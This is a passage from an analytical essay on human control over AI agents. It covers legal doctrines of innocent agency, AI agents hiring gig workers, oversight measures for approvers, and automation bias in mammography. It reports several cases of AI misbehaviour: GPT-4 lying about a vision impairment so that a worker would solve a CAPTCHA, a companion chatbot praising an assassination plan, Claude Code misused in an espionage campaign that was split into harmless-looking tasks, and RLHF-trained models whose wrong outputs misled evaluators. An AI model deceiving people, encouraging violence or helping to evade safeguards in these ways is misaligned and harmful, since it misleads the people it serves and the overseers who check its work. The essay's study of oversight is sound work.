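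Command responsibility fits the pyramid scheme better than treating the agent as a tool, because under it we ask why the user did not check on the agent for weeks. But the doctrine has traditionally required a crime by a human subordinate, so courts would have to adapt it for software that cannot form an intention. Outside the law of war, a legislature would probably have to create the duty first.

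Scharf and Bazzy also acknowledge that it is hard to say what a commander "should have known" about a system whose workings nobody can see. They say human control over such systems is often an illusion, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that bases guilt on command. If nobody can supervise a system properly, the mistake is the decision to use it, and it seems better to hold whoever made that decision responsible than the operator on duty.

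Another option is to punish the AI system itself. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) begins with a 2015 art project, a program that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and had its purchases sent to a Swiss gallery. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and the police seized the program along with the goods. Abbott and Sarch use the term "hard AI crimes" for cases in which nobody can identify a guilty human, and the pyramid scheme could be one.

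Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI systems is not justified, though they think a coherent argument for it exists. Punishment might deter future harm and express society's condemnation, and courts already convict companies whose defective procedures cause harm. Hallevy goes further and sees "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a company and convicting an AI system. Abbott and Sarch object that punishing AI would require radical changes to the law and might create confusion about guilt, or pressure to grant AI systems rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, together with wider civil liability. Krook adds that, in practice, a user can open a new chat window if a court shuts down one copy of an agent, while punishing the whole model also punishes copies that did nothing wrong.

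The case for a duty to supervise seems strongest when an agent goes beyond its instructions, because the user can at least perform that duty. Civil liability would help the people who lost money. But none of these theories changes what the hired workers knew when they did their jobs. Liability might persuade a developer to make its agent explain the purpose of every task, and that explanation would give the workers some control.

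### What AI agents hire people to do

The best-known early case comes from tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. OpenAI's technical report says that the model messaged a worker on the gig-work site TaskRabbit and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. A researcher operated the browser for the model, so it was not acting entirely on its own. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

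The worker knew what the task was. But CAPTCHAs are meant to keep machines out, so the important fact was whether the customer was a machine. The worker thought to ask about this, but could only ask the customer.

RentAHuman has since turned this kind of hiring into a business. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings on 20 February 2026, within weeks of the site's launch. Software had posted 99 of them through the site's interfaces for programs. Some accounts posted faster than a person normally would, including one that posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds. But a person can use software to post a listing, so these figures do not show how often an agent decided to hire someone.

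Workers could tell even less, because the site labelled the poster "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 that came through software. Mehta and Deshkumar also point out that workers see a task's description but not the aim behind it.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May 2026, of which only 72 carried an agent or bot label. About 48% of the listings required physical action. The share was 75% for those with an agent or bot label and 45% for those labelled human. We would expect this difference if agents hire people mainly because agents have no bodies. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

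Workers had to reveal far more than the people or programs that hired them did. YeckehZaare found that 31% of listings asked for proof of the worker's identity and 37% asked for photographs. The study did not measure how many listings explained what the work was for.

How much workers know about the tasks they carry out can vary widely. Krook quotes a listing in which an agent asked someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Anyone who took that job knew who had posted it, who wanted the drink and why. Pérez Colomé describes a listing in Porto that paid €9 to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and record a video. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason. The task was very probably harmless, but the worker had no way to find out.

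Even an explicit statement about who hired a worker can be misleading. Pérez Colomé also reports that someone earned $70 for holding a sign in Budapest that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the client was a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site. RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

It is also unclear how much of the advertised work people do. More than half of the 779 listings YeckehZaare collected had already been cancelled. Of the February listings, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those showed no worker in any of the places offered.

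Some jobs were plainly dishonest. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted 35 of their listings into six kinds of abuse, such as fraudulent accounts and impersonation, but counted 51 abusive listings when they later tested screening rules. The abusive share is therefore somewhere between 12% and 17%. One listing offered $60 an hour to pose as another person in job interviews and daily team meetings. Nobody who took that job could claim to be an innocent agent, because the description revealed the deception.

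### A chatbot that encouraged a would-be assassin

Jaswant Singh Chail knew what he was doing when a royal protection officer found him in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told the officer, "I am here to kill the Queen" (BBC, 2023). Krook wrongly places the incident at Buckingham Palace. In October 2023, Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *R -v- Chail*, 2023).

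Chail had created an AI companion called Sarai on the app Replika. According to Krook, when Chail said he was an assassin, the chatbot replied, "I'm impressed." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* says the judge accepted that the encouragement had influenced Chail but noted that he had intended to kill before those conversations.

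A person in Sarai's place would probably have been an accessory. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal said that a man who answers "oh goody" when told of a plan to kill his wife has given enough encouragement. But Chail would not have been that person's innocent agent, because he knew who his target was and what the crossbow was for.

It is harder to say how freely Chail acted. A prosecution psychiatrist said he had carefully planned his actions and had not fundamentally lost touch with reality. According to the BBC, a psychiatrist who had treated him thought his relationship with Sarai was highly relevant to a diagnosis of psychosis.

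Even if the second psychiatrist was right, the chatbot did not have the kind of control over Chail that H and P had over the policeman in the Cat King case. The plan to kill came from H and P, whereas Chail brought his own plan to the chatbot and it agreed with him. His illness may have reduced his control over himself, but that does not mean the chatbot gained control over him.

An agent that told people the truth about a murder plot would need to find someone like Chail for every job. Most people would say no, and some would call the police.

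### Many hands, and what they can see

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, relies on a similar idea. It observes that people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed "many hands", including soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, and that the attempt would fail if enough of them refused. Here the phrase refers to people who can stop a plan, whereas Coco's "problem of many hands" is the difficulty of deciding whom to blame.

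Askell and colleagues worry that AI systems could replace these people and so remove a check on power. They therefore want Claude to act as one of the many hands and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes their comparison with a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters".

History only partly supports the idea that informed people will refuse. East German border guards knew they were shooting at people who wanted to leave, and many officials who organised deportations knew where the trains were going. On RentAHuman, a listing related to one seeking an impersonator for job interviews attracted 72 applications. But a plan that needs many people may fail even if most of them would go along.

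Suppose a plan needs ten people who can't be replaced, and each would have a one in five chance of refusing if they understood it. If they decide independently, the plan has about an 11% chance of getting past all ten. If splitting the plan lowers each person's chance of refusing to one in a hundred, its chance of success rises to about 90%, and the same ten people provide almost no protection.

In real life, people do not decide independently. One soldier's refusal can give others the courage to refuse, and people who work together can compare what they know. The two plumbers would have discovered the problem if they had met in the corridor. Strangers who each take a single job from a website can neither see each other refuse nor compare what they know.

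Keeping people ignorant also causes problems for the planner, because someone who does not know the purpose of a job cannot deal sensibly with surprises. The nurse in *Michael*, for example, nearly defeated the mother's plan by putting the bottle away. The planner must either prepare for such surprises or explain more, which gives people more reasons to refuse.

A hiring platform is better placed than any single worker to notice a split plan because it can see all the jobs an account posts. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on their 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, only one of them wrongly. But they detect signs that make a single listing suspicious, such as requests to create accounts or many openings at very low pay, so a plan made up of ordinary errands would pass. To catch it, the platform would have to examine what an account's jobs would accomplish together.

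AI systems that act as the "many hands" have the same weakness. Help Net Security describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broke into a few. The attackers posed as a cybersecurity company testing its defences and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless. Humans planned the operation, and Claude carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work without seeing the whole plan.

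## Four conditions for keeping control, and how to test them

What the plumber knew, and could have refused, does not depend on whether the planner had a guilty mind. We can therefore leave the guilty planner out of the legal doctrines and keep the questions courts had to answer about the person in the middle. That person has control over what an act does if four conditions hold:

1. The person knows what the act will do, from a source that the planner does not control.
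2. The person is free to refuse.
3. The person can stop the act by refusing.
4. The person uses judgment, so that their decisions follow the merits of the plan.

This list combines several legal doctrines, and no court has adopted it. The need for knowledge comes from the cases on innocent agents, such as the nurse in *Michael*, and from the German idea of control through error. The cases on approvers add that this knowledge must come from an independent source, because Bailey could arrange what the police would see at Murdock's house. Freedom to refuse comes from the law on duress and coercion. The power to stop the act comes from the debate about replaceability, especially Ambos's point that a replacement may arrive too late. The need for judgment comes from the cases on children and insane people, and from the tax cases on directors who sign whatever they are given.

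Freedom to refuse is easy to confuse with the power to stop the act. Freedom depends on how refusing would affect the manager, while power depends on whether refusing would change what happens to the valve. A manager with a secure job may be free to refuse a ticket but unable to stop a colleague from approving it a minute later. Another manager may keep the sprinklers working by refusing, but lose their job for it.

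All four conditions come in degrees, so we need not draw lines where the courts do. Fear of dismissal does not excuse a crime under German law, but it matters for control to the extent that it changes what employees do. Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. A manager who is completely free to refuse the valve order will still approve it if nothing shows that it affects the sprinklers.

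### Tracking and tracing

The standard of meaningful human control requires people to have more than a nominal part in what a system does. It first arose in debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to turn it into a standard engineers could design for. They drew on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who held that we are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that we have accepted as our own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of how people decide, and arrive at two requirements, tracking and tracing.

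Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the facts they depend on. To test for this, we have to ask what the system would have done if the facts had been different. In one example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers on its test photos, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A maintenance agent that left sprinkler valves alone only because they were expensive to reach would have the same fault.

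Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its effects.

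Tracking and tracing differ from the four conditions mainly in that they apply to a whole system, and the human reasons in question may be those of a designer or a legislator. Suppose the building company's engineers had programmed the work-order system to hold every order that affects fire protection. The system could then be under meaningful human control even if the manager clicked without reading. That is a fair conclusion about the company, and the engineers might well meet all four conditions through the decision they made months earlier, but it gives us no reason to count the manager as a second safeguard.

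The four conditions also don't include awareness of being accountable, since a person can stop a bad plan even if they don't expect to be blamed for letting it through. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include it partly because it motivates people to prevent harm. That seems right, but people may also need some control to feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

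### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start with the individual overseer, which brings them closer to the legal list. They argue that an overseer can reliably reduce risks only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions:

- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. It excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.
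- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what to do about a risk.
- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Someone who has not slept, or whose mind wanders because the job is so dull, may lack it.
- Fitting intentions means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks.

Causal power is close to the power to stop the act, and self-control covers freedom to refuse and part of judgment. Epistemic access is weaker than the knowledge condition because Sterz and colleagues do not require an independent source in their definition, though they list independent thinking among the things that help. An overseer who sees the system's output first tends to notice the facts that fit it, so forming a view beforehand may be better. But an early view does not help if the planner has arranged the facts, as Bailey did, which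 is a good reason to make an independent source part of the condition.

A person can have control without having fitting intentions. A manager who wants the building to burn, and approves the valve order for that reason, is not being used by anyone else and does control the sprinklers. Sterz and colleagues would call this manager's oversight ineffective, as they do with a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour. They are asking whether someone is a good safeguard, which is a different question from whether that person has control. The fourth condition, as stated above, requires decisions that follow the merits, so it describes protective control.

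The sharpest disagreement is about blame. Sterz and colleagues say that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with fitting intentions. By this account, a manager who never opens the building drawings lacks epistemic access when the ticket arrives, and so is not morally responsible for failing to save the sprinklers. Yet many of us would blame the manager for not looking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can explain why: a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash and still be responsible for it, because of the earlier decision to drink. The manager can likewise be blamed for the earlier choice not to look, but still cannot catch the error when the ticket arrives.

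### Accepting, choosing and taking part

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, think conditions like these are too abstract because they do not distinguish between ways of connecting a person to a machine. They use an oracle machine, a device from the theory of computation that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead the machine to different results. Stopping the machine does not count as a result.

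This gives them three main types of set-up, each of which corresponds to a different way of using the answers to one problem to solve another, which computer scientists call a reduction:

| Type | What the human does | Example with a route planner | Formal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Lets the machine finish or stops it | Accepts or ignores the one route on offer | A function that does not depend on the human |
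| Endpoint action | Answers one real query, and the answer is the result | Picks the fastest or the most fuel-efficient route | Many-one reduction |
| Involved interaction | Answers several real queries, with no limit fixed in advance | Says "I want to visit my sibling", answers questions, and may end up taking a train | Turing reduction |

The manager's ticket is trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues classify the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 the same way. The driver could brake or take the wheel, but could not otherwise change how the system made decisions. The driver was looking down, allegedly at a phone. Someone who is not watching the road depends on the system to report hazards, and in this case the first warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to be of any use.

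Chiodo and colleagues want the law to require at least endpoint action, and ideally involved interaction. This is reasonable, because a manager who can only say no may prevent a bad order but cannot tell the agent to close a different valve. Still, a refusal can matter greatly to the people in the building even if it leaves the paper's formal result unchanged. The power to refuse is not "trivial" if the manager knows about the sprinklers and a refusal keeps the valve open.

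More interaction also does not guarantee more control. The agent could ask the manager which day would suit the tenants, how much to spend and which plumber to send. Each answer would change the order, so these are real queries, but none of them would mention the sprinklers. Chiodo and colleagues warn that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement. They also accept that the formal types leave out human limits. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice among more than a million options, but a person can manage only the questions.

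They identify a trade-off in which more back-and-forth between a person and a machine makes it harder to work out whose contribution led to the result. It is easy to hold someone responsible for a single click, even though they may have had little control, and much harder to do so for someone who shaped the plan at every stage and may have had a great deal.

### Measuring judgment

We can check knowledge, freedom and the power to stop an act by looking at the approver's situation. Judgment shows up only over many decisions. A simple measure is the difference between how often the approver stops bad plans and how often they stop good ones:

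D = P(stop | bad plan) − P(stop | good plan)

The first term is the probability that the approver stops a plan if it is bad, and the second is the probability that they stop it if it is good. Medical researchers use the same difference, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 plans, of which 10 are bad. The approver stops 40% of the bad plans and 2% of the good ones, so D is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. They stop 4 bad plans and let 6 through. They also stop about 200 of the 9,990 good plans, so only 4 of about 204 stops are right, or about 1 in 51.

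An approver who stops good and bad plans equally often has a D of zero. If they stop 2% of each, the share of bad plans among those that go ahead is still 1 in 1,000, the same as if the company deleted every fiftieth plan unread. With the approver whose D is 0.38, the share falls to about 1 in 1,630.

| Approver | Stops bad plans | Stops good plans | D | Bad plans that pass | Good plans stopped |
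|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Stops 2% at random | 2% | 2% | 0 | about 10 | about 200 |
| The approver in the example | 40% | 2% | 0.38 | 6 | about 200 |
| Equally perceptive, quicker to stop | 81.6% | 18.4% | 0.63 | about 2 | about 1,840 |
| Stops everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 9,990 |

The last row shows why we have to subtract the second term. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking an AI system's work as a detection task, and points out that scoring only the errors a person catches rewards people for being suspicious. If no written rule forbids an action, the paper counts refusing it as a false alarm and recommends raising the matter with whoever has the right to decide.

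The same work uses formulas from signal detection theory to measure how well people tell good plans from bad ones separately from how readily they stop a plan. By these measures, the approver in the example and the one quicker to stop plans are equally perceptive. The quicker one has a much higher D but makes about 394 extra needless stops for each extra bad plan caught. That is justified only if a missed bad plan does more harm than 394 delayed repairs, which may be true for sprinklers but is very unlikely for light bulbs. D therefore shows whether decisions depend on a plan's merits, but the company still has to decide how cautious it wants its managers to be.

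D can also be negative. The manager who wants the building to burn would stop safe orders and approve dangerous ones. An honest manager would do the same if their information made bad plans look better than good ones.

Researchers who study AI advice use a similar measure based on acceptance rates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares how often people accept correct and incorrect advice after initially disagreeing with it. For the approver in the example, the rates are 98% for correct advice and 60% for incorrect advice, and the difference is again 0.38.

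*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's share in determining what a system does as H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the action taken, Y is everything the machine worked out, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of our uncertainty about the action that remains once we know Y. In the paper's model of a weapon system with a perfectly rational operator, the operator's share falls below 20% if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets.

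Douer and Meyer's measure helps identify people whose presence makes no difference. It also supports the knowledge condition, because they conclude that people have a significant share only if they contribute something of their own, such as an independent source of information. But a manager who decided every ticket by tossing a coin would score 1, the maximum, because the coin toss can't be predicted from the agent's calculations. That manager's D would be zero. Influencing what happens is not enough for control if the influence has nothing to do with the merits of the decision.

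*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies ultimately care about this reduction, but it depends on the agent as well as the overseer. If the agent improved until only 1 plan in 10,000 was bad, the approver in the example would prevent a tenth as many bad plans despite being just as good at the job.

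### Testing approvers and approval steps

A company cannot learn much about D from its ordinary records. The approver in the example stops about 204 plans in 10,000, and the one who stops 2% at random stops 200, so their rejection rates are almost identical. Bad plans are also too rare for the records to show how often an approver catches them. If an approver stops 4 out of 10 bad plans, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

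*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes a better method, in which testers mix proposals containing serious errors in with the real ones and block them before they can take effect. If the approver stops 40 of 100 planted proposals, the plausible range for their true catch rate narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. If approval turns out to be a formality, the paper treats the agent as more autonomous than the company's policy states. Testers would have to repeat the exercise, because approvers get used to prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval fatigue.

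Testing with planted plans also has limits. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of empirical testing with checklists. Checklists are cheap, but they can show that a stop button exists without showing that anyone uses it well. Empirical tests cost far more, and their results may not carry over to another setting. They also require agreement on which outputs are bad, which is easy for a valve that feeds sprinklers but much harder for a hiring decision that may be unfair. Finally, testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and in the valve example perhaps nobody had thought of the sprinklers.

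The power to stop an act needs its own test. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends sending a real rejection through the process to see whether it stops anything. A plan should count as stopped only if the act did not happen. If colleagues later approve half of the plans the approver in the example refuses, good and bad alike, D drops from 0.38 to 0.19, although the approver has not changed.

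Before any of this, it helps to check that the approver is a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examined the approval records of a financial technology start-up that used coding agents. When the company was enforcing its approval rule, every change to the main body of code had an approval on record, but agents had submitted 71 of those approvals. The records showed which account had approved a change, but not who had made the decision.

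### The valve example, one fact at a time

In the first version of this case, the manager has control. The company's fire-safety engineer keeps the pipe drawings, which show that the valve feeds the sprinklers. The agent can read the drawings but not alter them. Company rules protect managers who refuse an order, and a refused order stays closed until the engineer has looked at it. The manager checks the drawings and refuses the order, so the sprinklers keep working.

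Now suppose the agent maintains the drawings and its version leaves out the branch to the sprinklers. The manager checks just as carefully and approves the order. A second manager who checked the same drawing would approve it too, so adding another approver would not help.

Now suppose the engineer has the drawings back, but managers lose their bonus if they block a saving. The manager knows exactly what the valve does and could keep it open. Some managers would still refuse the change, while others would approve it and hope there was no fire. The company has weakened their control but not removed it. We would also blame a manager who approved here far more than the one with the faulty drawing, who had less control.

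In the next variation, the bonus is restored, but the system now responds to a refusal by passing the order to whichever manager is available. That manager is in a hurry and approves it. The first manager knew the facts, was free to refuse, judged the matter correctly and refused, but the building still loses its fire protection.

In the final case, refusals count again and only the manager's habits change. The drawing is one click away, but the manager approves everything labelled "routine". This manager's D is zero, even though the company has provided everything a careful manager would need.

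In the original story, the manager could have stopped the order by refusing, and nothing suggests that the manager was afraid to do so, but the manager lacked knowledge. A line on the ticket taken from the engineer's drawings would have helped more than a more senior title or a second signature. The plumber may have been better placed than the manager, because the red paint on a pipe is information that the agent does not control.

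The engineer's drawings are not enough if separate orders close two supplies, as with the two plumbers. To control whether the sprinklers stop working, a manager would also need someone or something other than the agent to provide a list of the other open orders.

### Are these doctrines only for assigning blame?

A lawyer might object that courts developed innocent agency and perpetration by means to decide whom to punish, and that these doctrines have no authority for other purposes. Their limits reflect fairness to defendants, the need for predictable rules and sometimes a wish to convict. On this view, using them to assess a work-order system makes an engineering opinion seem to have legal authority it lacks.

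The objection is right that the legal boundaries, such as the fixed age of 14 in German law and the 2026 ruling on hidden purposes in Field's case, should be left to the courts. But the facts judges had to find, about what people knew and whether they could have refused, are as useful for preventing an accident as for judging one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about tracing, which they do not want people to use only to assign blame afterwards.

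Sterz and colleagues reached a similar list by asking how an overseer can reduce risk, without using criminal cases. This gives the four conditions some support, but less than a fully independent result would, because they drew on philosophical accounts of moral responsibility, which may share some assumptions with the law. The conditions should be judged by whether they predict who can stop a bad plan, which can be tested by planting bad plans and by examining real rejections.

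The objection does rule out using the conditions to decide whether a manager is guilty in court. A court should not acquit a manager just because they fail the conditions, or convict one just because they meet them.

### Would trusting an expert fail the test?

We constantly act on plans we cannot check. A patient agrees to an operation on the surgeon's advice, and a pilot takes off in an aircraft that other people designed and inspected. Neither has complete, independent knowledge of what will happen. If the knowledge condition means that they are mere instruments, it also seems to imply that people lack real control in most of modern life.

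The condition is less demanding than that. It requires knowledge of the effects that matter for the decision, and the independent source can be another expert. The patient can ask a second surgeon, and the pilot can rely on an inspector who does not answer to the manufacturer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots should check whether their working environment will let them do what they ought to do, or have others inspect it. Designers should not make such checks unduly difficult. A manager who relies on a fire-safety engineer's drawings is delegating to an expert and meets the condition.

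Some ordinary delegation fails the test, and we should accept that result. A patient who simply trusts the surgeon controls whether the operation takes place, but has almost no control over whether the surgeon cuts in the right place. Hospitals rely on the surgeon and colleagues in the operating theatre to catch that kind of mistake. The surgeon knows what the cut will do and can stop, and so can the colleagues. The patient has therefore handed control to people who can exercise it. If a manager trusts the agent and the plumber trusts the manager, there may be nobody in the chain who can exercise control.

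A harder version of the objection concerns an agent that plans better than any available expert. A sensible manager would defer to it nearly always, and under Douer and Meyer's model the manager's share in the outcome would shrink towards zero. Deferring could still be the right policy, and it might well make the building safer. The company should then admit that the agent is running the maintenance, and rely for protection on something other than the manager's approval, such as a lock on the sprinkler valves that only the fire-safety engineer can open.

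## What an approver can know about an AI system's plan

Unlike a lock on the sprinkler valves, a manager's approval protects the building only if the manager knows, or can find out, what the order will do. When an AI agent does the planning, most of what the approver knows about the plan usually comes from the agent.

### How an agent shapes what its approver sees

In the valve example, the agent chose the valve and wrote the ticket. Offering the manager more options might not have helped, because the agent would have chosen those too. A manager who has to pick one of three valves may never consider leaving all three open.

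Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its steps on screen. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Two people noticed this, one of them only because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

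In another task, the agent's log recorded three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the browser on the same screen showed only two.

These mistakes resemble control through error, as with the nurse and the poisoned syringe. Like the nurse, the participants misunderstood what they were accepting, although nothing suggests the agent estimated the youth price to trick anyone. In one respect an honest mistake is harder to deal with than a lie, because questioning could get the truth from a liar but not from an agent that has overlooked it.

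An approver cannot rely on checking only the finished product. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to assess an agent's actions while it is working, because agents make errors at rates and in patterns that a review of their outputs does not detect.

### Training on human approval can make errors harder to see

Some errors are hard to see because of how developers train the system. Developers train many language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training may reward both.

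*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, using the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its answers. The other wrote computer programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

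After training, people approved more of the outputs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators also accepted a larger share of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from a similar task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
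| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result is the most worrying for approvers because the students did look for their own evidence, by writing a few simple tests for each program. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. After training, its wrong programs could pass all of them, although the model had never seen the tests. Training had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, and people tend to write similar ones. The programs had also become harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing.

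Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. A detector that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them did little better than chance on programs from these models, so a search for signs of deliberate deception may miss this problem altogether. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

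The models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and the evaluators had little time, so the size of the effect may differ today. But the same thing could happen to the maintenance agent if the company trained it on which tickets managers approve. Tickets that mention complications probably get fewer approvals, so the agent might learn to leave them out.

### Radiologists who can see the image for themselves

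Radiologists should be in a better position than the manager. When an AI system rates a mammogram, they can look at the mammogram themselves. It comes from the X-ray machine, not the AI, so it is the kind of independent source that the knowledge condition requires. Even so, radiologists are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

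| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because Dratsch and colleagues had simulated the AI. They also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, but did not compare reading with AI to reading without it.

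A newer British study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, made that second comparison with a commercial tool. It tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the results published in July 2026, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the final test set. The readers found a median of 71% of those 14 cancers without AI and 39% with it.

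The readers handled false alarms much better. On healthy scans that the AI had wrongly marked, they were right more often with AI (39%) than without it (21%). A mark shows the reader where to look, so the reader can decide that the spot is harmless, but nothing prompts a second look at a cancer the AI has missed. The valve ticket had the same fault, since the word "routine" gave the manager nothing specific to check.

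False alarms may mislead less experienced people more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases.

The eye tracking offers a partial explanation for the missed cancers. When the AI had missed a cancer, the British readers fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time. These changes are small compared with the fall of 32 percentage points. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it. A 2025 study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found that radiologists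 using AI spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The study described this as a more efficient search, and accuracy improved. But a reader would have to search the rest of the breast to find anything the AI had missed.

### Why AI-supported screening still works better

These results seem to conflict with those of the largest trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it. Both groups of radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

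A likely reason the radiologists in the Swedish trial did better than those in the experiments is that the experiments concentrated on cases the AI got wrong, while the trial counted every case. Access to the image cannot explain the difference, because both groups saw the images.

Both results can be true of the same tool. Suppose it misses one cancer in ten, and radiologists find 32 percentage points fewer of those cancers because they rely on it. That lowers the overall detection rate by 3.2 points. If the tool also helps them find 11 points more of the remaining cancers, that adds 9.9 points. Overall detection then rises by 6.7 points, the same as in the Swedish trial, even though the radiologists have become much worse at correcting the tool. All the inputs except the 32 points are invented, but the example shows that we can learn little from a higher overall detection rate about how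 well people catch the machine's mistakes.

The Swedish hospitals used the AI to highlight suspicious areas and also to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. The trial therefore tested the whole screening process, and its detection rates do not show how often a radiologist overruled the AI.

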